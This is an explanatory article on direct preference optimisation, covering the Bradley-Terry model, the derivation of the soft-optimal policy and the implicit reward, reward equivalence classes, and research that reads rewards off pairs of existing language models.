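# Implicit reward models in direct preference optimisation and the statistical difficulty of learning from preferences

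## Learning from preferences: the reward model, the policy and the question between them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to score responses roughly as people would, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate network. The paper also showed that the trained language model's probabilities can serve as scores, so the language model is also a reward model.

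Both methods belong to post-training, the further training of a language model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Preference fine-tuning deals mostly with style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. DPO has become a common way of doing it. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the same book, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant.

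### A language model as a policy

Language models work on tokens, pieces of text that may be whole words or parts of words. "Learning" can be one token, or it can be two, "learn" and "-ing", as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling one token, appending it and repeating the step produces a response $y$. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

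$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the response.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy if we treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, or if we treat the prompt as the situation and the entire response as the action. The product above gives the probability of a response in terms of the probabilities of its tokens, and papers on DPO switch freely between the two descriptions.

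Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{245}$ different responses of 48 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. That is too many to store a separate probability for each, so in practice a policy is a neural network with a limited number of adjustable parameters. Changing a parameter to make one response more probable also changes the probabilities of many others.

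Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues the same kind of training on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI system whose demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. Pretraining and SFT both use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. A frozen copy of the model after SFT usually becomes the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Later training starts from this policy and penalises the model for moving away from it.

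Training a model to imitate demonstrations has drawbacks. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that maximum likelihood does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones. Good demonstrations are also expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

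### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking one as chosen and the other as rejected. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, in which the prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it was worth checking a recent source. The human rater preferred GPT-4's answer, perhaps because of the correct name, the caveat or the fuller reply. The label doesn't distinguish between these reasons, because it carries only one bit of information about the two responses as wholes.

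Preference labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project agreed at about the same rate. A useful model of preferences therefore has to give the probability of a choice, not just the winner.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the standard assumption. It supposes that every response has a reward $r(x, y)$, a single number for its quality as an answer to the prompt, and that the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

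$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.50, and reward differences of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Two labellers who independently judge a pair with a reward difference of 1 agree only 61% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, 73% agreement would need a difference of about 1.6.

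Zeng and colleagues derive the logistic formula by supposing that a person perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve.

The assumption is still strong. It says that each response has a single score and, in its basic form, that this score is the same for every labeller. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) accept that this is unreasonable for data pooled from many raters, but they still use the model for most of their analysis, as does most DPO theory.

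### Fitting an explicit reward model

An explicit reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a whole response and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by replacing the last layer, which converts the network's internal activations into token probabilities, with a new layer that has a single output. The reward is a weighted sum of the activations after the final token, $r(x, y) = u \cdot h(x, y)$, where $h(x, y)$ is the list of those activations and $u$ holds the weights of the new layer.

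Maximum likelihood then supplies the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Write $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. Bradley-Terry gives each observed choice a probability. The probability of a whole dataset of $n$ independent choices is the product of these, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign and averaging gives

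$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$$

A pair adds 0.31 to the sum when the chosen response's reward is 1 higher than the rejected response's, 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, and 1.31 when the chosen response's reward is 1 lower. Training therefore raises the rewards of chosen responses relative to those of rejected ones, most strongly for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

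Statisticians will recognise this loss. Suppose that the activations $h$ stay fixed and only the weights $u$ change. The difference in rewards is then

$$r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-) = u \cdot \big(h(x, y^+) - h(x, y^-)\big)$$

and minimising $L$ is ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The input is the difference between the two lists of activations, and the outcome is that the chosen response wins. There is no intercept, because a constant added to both rewards drops out of the difference. For a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the regression has 4,096 coefficients. Developers normally train the rest of the network too, so the activations shift during training and the problem is no longer a simple regression, but the loss is the same.

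Reward models fitted in this way predict human choices about as well as people predict one another's. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into groups and trained reward models on all groups but one. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices by the group left out.

### Training the policy against the reward

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to look for the policy whose responses have the highest average reward. That tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only reliable on responses like the ones in its training data. A policy that moves far enough away will find text that scores well and reads badly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

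$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy in training. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

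$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference is the average of ln(p/q) over responses sampled from the trained policy, where p is a response's probability under the trained policy and q is its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If the reference gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37.

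The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises divergence from the reference. If the same two responses are equally probable under the reference and have rewards of 1 and 0, the policy that maximises the objective produces the better one with probability 0.73 when $\beta = 1$, 0.88 when $\beta = 0.5$, and above 0.9999 when $\beta = 0.1$. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the policy stays to the reference and the less it favours high-reward responses. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained.

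In two-stage training, developers sample responses from the model after SFT and ask people to compare them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts and had labellers rank four to nine responses to each, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In the first stage, developers fit the explicit reward model to the pairs. In the second, they train the policy with reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts from the score $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference. PPO then raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse, limiting the size of each step. This stage needs prompts but no further human labels. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on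 responses from the new policy.

The results made the method standard. Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, though both had 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT's reward model had only 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training larger ones could be unstable. The method is complex because several large networks have to run together and the policy has to keep generating text throughout the second stage.

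### Is a policy as easy to learn as a reward model?

DPO avoids most of that cost by fitting the policy to the preference pairs with the same logistic loss, putting $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ where the explicit reward used to stand. This log-ratio is the implicit reward. The explicit and the implicit reward model can share their data, their loss and the network they start from, and differ only in how one computes the score, as Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

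Two statistical concepts help compare how hard the reward model and the policy are to learn. A function class is the set of all functions a model can express as its parameters vary. These functions are scoring rules for a reward model and policies for a language model. Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to get within a given error of the right answer with high probability. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a typical result for rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ known features. The error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

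A policy can be fitted directly to preferences and then read as a reward model. It is unclear whether this makes the policy as easy to learn as a reward model. It might, since the loss and the labels are the same, but a reward model only has to score finished text, while a policy has to get the probability of every next token right. Swamy and colleagues also observe that two-stage training often beats direct fitting on the same preference data, which is another reason for doubt. Their observation is surprising, because passing the data through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any.

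The extra difficulty, if there is any, could have several causes. One is limited capacity: the best policy may lie outside the policy class even when the true reward lies inside the reward class, or the reverse. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, separate this from the effect of limited data, which can leave one model badly estimated where the other is already accurate. The pairs may also have poor coverage, including few of the responses the trained policy later generates. Two models that fit the training pairs equally well may still generalise differently, ranking new responses in different orders. Researchers disagree about how much each of these matters, and whether it matters that judging an answer can be simpler to learn than writing one.

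## How a trained policy defines a reward

DPO needs no separate reward model because the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward function, a short formula gives the policy that maximises the objective. Inverting the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues combined this inverted formula with the Bradley-Terry model to obtain a loss that contains only the policy and the reference policy.

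Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. The reference policy is therefore most likely to produce A, the response with the lowest reward.

### Solving for the best policy

Fix one prompt $x$. The reward and the KL penalty are both averages over responses sampled from $\pi$, so they combine into one average:

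$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[ r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) \big]$$

Since $r = \beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, all three terms fit inside one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)} \right]$$

The denominator is almost a policy. It is positive for every response, but over all responses it adds up to

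$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

instead of one. This sum is the partition function. Dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Now replace the denominator in $J$ with $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$. The partition function does not depend on the response, so it comes out of the average, and what remains is a KL divergence:

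$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the penalty in the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$, usually called the soft-optimal policy, is the only policy that maximises the objective, and the maximum is $\beta \log Z(x)$. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the result in this form, under the conditions that the policies all give positive probability to the same responses and that $Z(x)$ is finite.

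In the example, the calculation looks like this:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Soft-optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 2.79$, and dividing each entry by 2.79 gives the fifth. The objective is 1.03 for the soft-optimal policy, which equals $\log Z$. It is 0.70 for the reference, whose average reward is 0.70 and whose penalty is zero. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, so its objective is 0.39, which is lower than the untrained reference's.

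Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. The formula was well known before DPO, but people had to use it indirectly.

### Earlier versions of the formula

Rafailov and colleagues credit the solution to earlier work, starting with Peters and Schaal's 2007 paper on robot control. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) traces the later work. Three methods from 2010 to 2019 (relative entropy policy search, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation and advantage-weighted regression) fit a network to $\pi^*$ by maximum likelihood, giving better actions more weight. Soft Q-learning, from 2017, describes the same kind of policy through Bellman equations, which relate the value of a situation to the values of those that can follow it. It belongs to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the objective rewards a policy for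 randomness. This objective is the same as the KL-regularised one with a uniform reference, apart from a constant.

Researchers had also used the relation in reverse before DPO. IQ-Learn, a 2021 method, learns a single function from demonstrations and derives both a policy and a reward from it. DPO's new step was to apply the reversed relation to preference pairs, where the partition function cancels.

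### From the policy to the loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\hat r_\pi$ stands for the implicit reward of a policy $\pi$:

$$\hat r_\pi(x,y) = \beta \big[ \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big]$$

In the example, the implicit rewards in the last column of the table are the true rewards less $\log Z$, which is 1.03.

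The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ drops out:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big( \hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) - \hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_2) \big)$$

The implicit rewards of C and B differ by 0.97 + 0.03 = 1, just as their true rewards do, so both sets of rewards give a probability of 0.73 that people choose C over B.

Up to this point $\pi^*$ is the soft-optimal policy for people's true reward, which nobody knows. DPO puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and fits it by maximum likelihood. The loss is

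$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x_i)} \right)$$

This is the loss for an explicit reward model, with the implicit reward substituted for the explicit one. Rafailov and colleagues give a similar version for rankings of more than two responses.

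The loss takes little compute. Each pair needs four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model, and training samples no new text. Lambert points out that developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, which halves peak memory. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in most experiments and 0.5 for summarisation. For the reference, they used the SFT model that had written the responses if they had it, and otherwise a model they first fine-tuned on the chosen responses.

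### What a training step does

Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for the implicit reward of the policy in training. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, so for a single pair the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta \, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big) \Big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \Big]$$

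Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front is a weight that scales this change. It equals the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.27 when the chosen response's implicit reward is higher than the rejected one's by 1, and to 0.05 when it is higher by 3. If it is lower by 1, the weight is 0.73.

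The weight also makes training stop at the right policy. In the example, people choose C over B in 73% of comparisons and B over C in the other 27%. When the implicit rewards of C and B differ by exactly 1, each pair in which C won has a weight of 0.27 and each pair in which B won has a weight of 0.73. Pairs won by C are more common but have less weight, so their updates cancel those from pairs won by B. The same happens for the other two pairs of responses when their implicit rewards differ by the true amounts, so with enough data the policy settles at probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

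Without the weight, the gradient would not involve the reference policy, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does not depend on $\theta$ and so drops out of the bracket. Rafailov and colleagues tried a method of this kind, unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without weighting the pairs. Its summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when" repeated.

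Rafailov et al. (2023) also tested how well DPO optimises the objective it is derived from. GPT-2-large continued movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure both the reward and the divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true reward. In principle, PPO with the true reward should reach the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence, so it must have failed to fully optimise the objective in this experiment.

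### The assumption that every policy is available

The derivation concludes that the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is true only if the model can express $\pi^*$. Real language models may not be able to. Rafailov and colleagues say in their appendix that they work with a "general non-parametric policy class". *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) calls this a tabular class, meaning that each response to each prompt has its own freely adjustable probability. A neural network has too few parameters for that, so its implicit rewards are only a small subset of all possible reward functions. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO still finds the right policy if the true reward is in that subset.

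Suppose that the network cannot distinguish B from C and always keeps their probabilities in the ratio 3 to 2, as in the reference. The best policy it can express has probabilities of 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32, which give implicit rewards of −0.93, 0.47 and 0.47. B and C get the same implicit reward although their true rewards differ by 1, and adding a constant to all the rewards cannot correct this.

The derivation also needs a reference policy that gives every response a positive probability. Language models meet this condition in practice, because their output layer gives every token a positive probability.

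Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO needs a further assumption: the soft-optimal policy must give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This assumption can fail. In the example with $\beta = 2$, the soft-optimal probabilities of A and B are 0.325 and 0.322, so the policy slightly favours A although B has the higher reward. The stronger penalty keeps the policy too close to the reference, which favours A. But the algebra does not depend on the assumption. The implicit rewards of A and B still differ by exactly 1, and substituting them into the Bradley-Terry model still gives the correct probability of 0.73. Two-stage training would aim for the same policy, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They are right to warn, though, that in practice the DPO loss can fall while the policy remains more likely to write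 the rejected response than the chosen one.

### Reading a reward off any policy

Any policy $\pi$ that gives every response a positive probability is soft-optimal for its own implicit reward. If $r(x,y) = \hat r_\pi(x,y)$, then $\exp(r/\beta) = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Substituting this into the formula for the soft-optimal policy cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves $\pi(y \mid x)/Z(x)$. Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ over all responses, which is one, so the formula gives $\pi$.

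This holds even for a policy that nobody trained. Suppose a random number generator picks probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for A, B and C. With the same reference and $\beta = 1$, this policy is the exact optimum for rewards of −0.92, −0.41 and 1.10, even though no process maximised those rewards. During DPO training, the implicit reward changes at every step along with the parameters. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* notes that the identity does not mean that training maximises a fixed score.

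If developers trained a model against a particular reward, we can recover that reward, minus $\beta \log Z(x)$, from the model's log-ratio. This requires that training reached the exact optimum and that we know $\beta$ and have the right reference policy.

Without $\beta$, we can recover the order of the responses by reward, but not the scale of the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying the reward by some number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. For example, rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with $\beta = 2$ give the same policy as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with $\beta = 1$.

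A wrong reference does more damage. Using a uniform reference with the example's soft-optimal policy gives reward differences of 0.49 and 0.59, when both should be 1. Using a reference of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 reverses the order, so A appears to be the best response. Stopping training early also distorts the differences. A policy that has only reached probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 has implicit reward differences of 0.51 and 0.69.

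Published models rarely meet all of these conditions. Developers often train in several stages, leave the intermediate models unreleased and do not report $\beta$. A log-ratio between two public models is therefore best treated as a measure of how they differ, which may or may not resemble a reward used in training.

### Rewards computed from existing models

The log-ratio can still be useful without being the original reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, used it to transfer fine-tuning from a small model to a large one. They took the log-ratio between a small fine-tuned model and its base model as the reward, and a large base model as the new reference. Before normalisation, the log-probabilities of the soft-optimal policy are those of Llama-2-base 70B plus those of Llama-2-chat 7B minus those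 of Llama-2-base 7B. The resulting probabilities don't sum to one, because the large model has replaced the small one as the reference. Correcting this exactly would require summing over all responses, so they approximated the correction by rescaling the probabilities at each token.

They tested the method on three model families, with GPT-4 as the judge. On average, it closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models. One family used Vicuna models, which came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations, so there was no reward to recover and the log-ratio only recorded what fine-tuning had changed. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) describes a nearly identical method called proxy-tuning.

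Other researchers compute rewards from models that have only learned to imitate text, drawing on inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the approach behind IQ-Learn to language models. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, proved that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, equivalent to one that inverse reinforcement learning would find from the same text. Such a reward favours responses that resemble the training text, which are not necessarily the ones people would prefer.

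Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, computed a reward of this kind from a fine-tuned model relative to a baseline. Training the model further against this reward improved its results on instruction-following benchmarks. The improvement has to come from some difference between the two objectives. If the baseline is also the reference and $\beta$ stays the same, the fine-tuned model is already soft-optimal for its own log-ratio, and further training should change nothing.

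The two models need not be related by training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked which reward would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They scored all 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share as answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The word "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that they compared. Explicit reward models differ in a similar way. Those built on Llama tend to favour words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma tend to favour words about relationships.

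Christian and colleagues multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities, because the raw log-ratio can be large even for tokens that neither model is likely to write. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a million, the log-ratio is 6.9. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to favour ten words connected with authority, and the weighted score picked out those words better than the alternatives they tried. The weighted score is a sensible way to describe how two models differ, but Llama is no longer the soft-optimal policy when that score is used as the reward.

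A more practical use is grading work in progress. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes training a log-ratio on labels for complete solutions to mathematics problems, then using it to score each step. Adding labels for the steps did not improve the results further. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) skipped the extra training and used pairs of public models, such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base version, to score AI agents that shop online or handle customer requests. An agent's text includes unpredictable material from outside, such as a customer's reply, so even at the exact optimum the log-ratio gives the advantage rather than the reward itself. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average action at that point.

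Oh and colleagues had each agent attempt a task eight times and kept the attempt with the highest score. Averaged over four benchmarks, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 54.7% to 62.1%, and that of Gemma4-4B from 33.1% to 38.8%. The best of the separately trained reward models reached 54.9% and 33.6%. They chose how to combine the token scores separately for each task, which somewhat inflates the method's results, but they report that a single fixed rule also beat the alternatives.

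Oh and colleagues also tested how much the choice of reference matters. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct themselves on two puzzle games and used the log-ratio to choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, where moves have predictable effects, the log-ratio with the true reference picked a successful attempt every time. With the base model as the reference, it beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. In FrozenLake, where one move in five goes astray, the choice of reference made little difference, and even the true one fell far short of perfect selection. For the public models, they had to assume that training had come close to the optimum, which they concede is very hard to check from outside.

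## What cancels in a comparison, and what preferences cannot determine

The partition function drops out of the DPO loss because it depends on the prompt and not on the response. The same is true of any function of the prompt, $f(x)$. Adding it to the reward of every response leaves the difference between any two rewards unchanged, so $r$ and $r + f$ give every pair the same choice probabilities. In the example with responses A, B and C, rewards of 100, 101 and 102 fit people's choices exactly as well as 0, 1 and 2. Lamparth and colleagues point out that collecting more comparisons does not resolve this ambiguity.

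### Reward equivalence classes

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. All reward functions in an equivalence class predict the same preferences and have the same soft-optimal policy. The policy is the same because adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies both $Z(x)$ and every response's $\exp(r/\beta)$ by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. We therefore don't need to know which member of the class is the true reward to find this policy.

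Their main theorem is that every class contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference gives every response a positive probability. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any member of the class produces this reward. If two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both gave rewards of this form in the same class, the rewards would differ by some $f(x)$, so $\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ for every response $y$. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ must be one and $f(x)$ must be zero.

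DPO thus picks the member of each class for which the partition function equals one. Explicit reward models also need a convention, and developers often shift the rewards so that they average zero. If we take the average over the reference policy's responses, the rewards of A, B and C become −0.70, 0.30 and 1.30. DPO's convention gives −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which have the same differences.

### What the cancellation saves

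The cancellation avoids the sum over all responses in $Z(x)$, which is infeasible to compute. No information is lost, because comparisons contain none about $Z(x)$. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies $Z(x)$ by $\exp(c/\beta)$ but leaves every choice probability unchanged. The partition function of the true reward therefore cannot be estimated from comparisons, even with unlimited data and computing power.

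After the cancellation, a reward model and a policy still have the same number of unknowns to learn. With $K$ possible responses to a prompt, a full set of comparisons determines $K - 1$ independent reward differences, and a policy has $K - 1$ free probabilities because they sum to one. For responses A, B and C, there are two unknowns in each case. If a reward model is easier to learn than a policy, the reason must therefore lie in the networks, the data or the training.

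Two-stage training does not compute $Z(x)$ either. Rafailov and colleagues show that $\beta \log Z(x)$ acts as a baseline in reinforcement learning, which is subtracted from the reward to make training steadier. Leaving it out does not change the best policy, but it can make the gradient estimates very noisy. Developers approximate the baseline by training another network to predict it, which can be hard, or by subtracting the reward of a human-written answer, which is effectively a single-sample estimate. DPO's form of the reward needs no baseline.

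### Rankings, other link functions and other penalties

People sometimes rank several responses instead of choosing between two. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: a person picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For a ranking $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K$, the probability is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(r(x,y_k))}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp(r(x,y_j))}$$

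Adding $f(x)$ to the rewards multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(f(x))$, so $f(x)$ cancels at each step. In the example, the ranking C, B, A has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49 whether we use the true rewards or the implicit ones.

The prompt-dependent term cancels whenever the preference probability depends only on the reward difference, even if the function isn't logistic. Thurstone's 1927 model, for example, assumes normally distributed errors and replaces $\sigma$ with the cumulative normal distribution. A 73% preference then corresponds to a reward difference of 0.62, in units of the standard deviation of the combined error, instead of 1 under the logistic model. The term would not cancel if the probability of choosing a response were its share of the total reward. Rewards of 2 and 1 would then give the first response a probability of 2/3, and adding 1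 to both would lower it to 3/5.

The penalty can change too. An f-divergence is a general measure of how far $\pi$ lies from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It has the form $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(u)$, where $u = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and $f$ is a convex function; KL is the case $f(u) = u \log u$. If we maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this penalty, while requiring that the probabilities add up to one, every response with a positive probability under the best policy satisfies

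$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(u) + \lambda(x)$$

where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$, and $\lambda(x)$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the requirement on the sum. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, place DPO in a broad family of losses built on such differences, which also covers variants with other f-divergences and other loss shapes.

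The condition about positive probabilities can fail with the chi-squared penalty, $f(u) = (u-1)^2/2$, for which $f'(u) = u - 1$. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy in the example has probabilities of 0.15, 0.39 and 0.46, and the formula recovers the true reward differences of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy never produces A, and its other probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. The formula then gives a difference of 0.6 between B and A instead of 1. The multiplier still cancels, but because A's probability is zero, the formula no longer reflects how low A's reward is. A KL penalty prevents this because its derivative falls without limit as a probability approaches zero. Adding some KL to the chi-squared penalty has the same effect.

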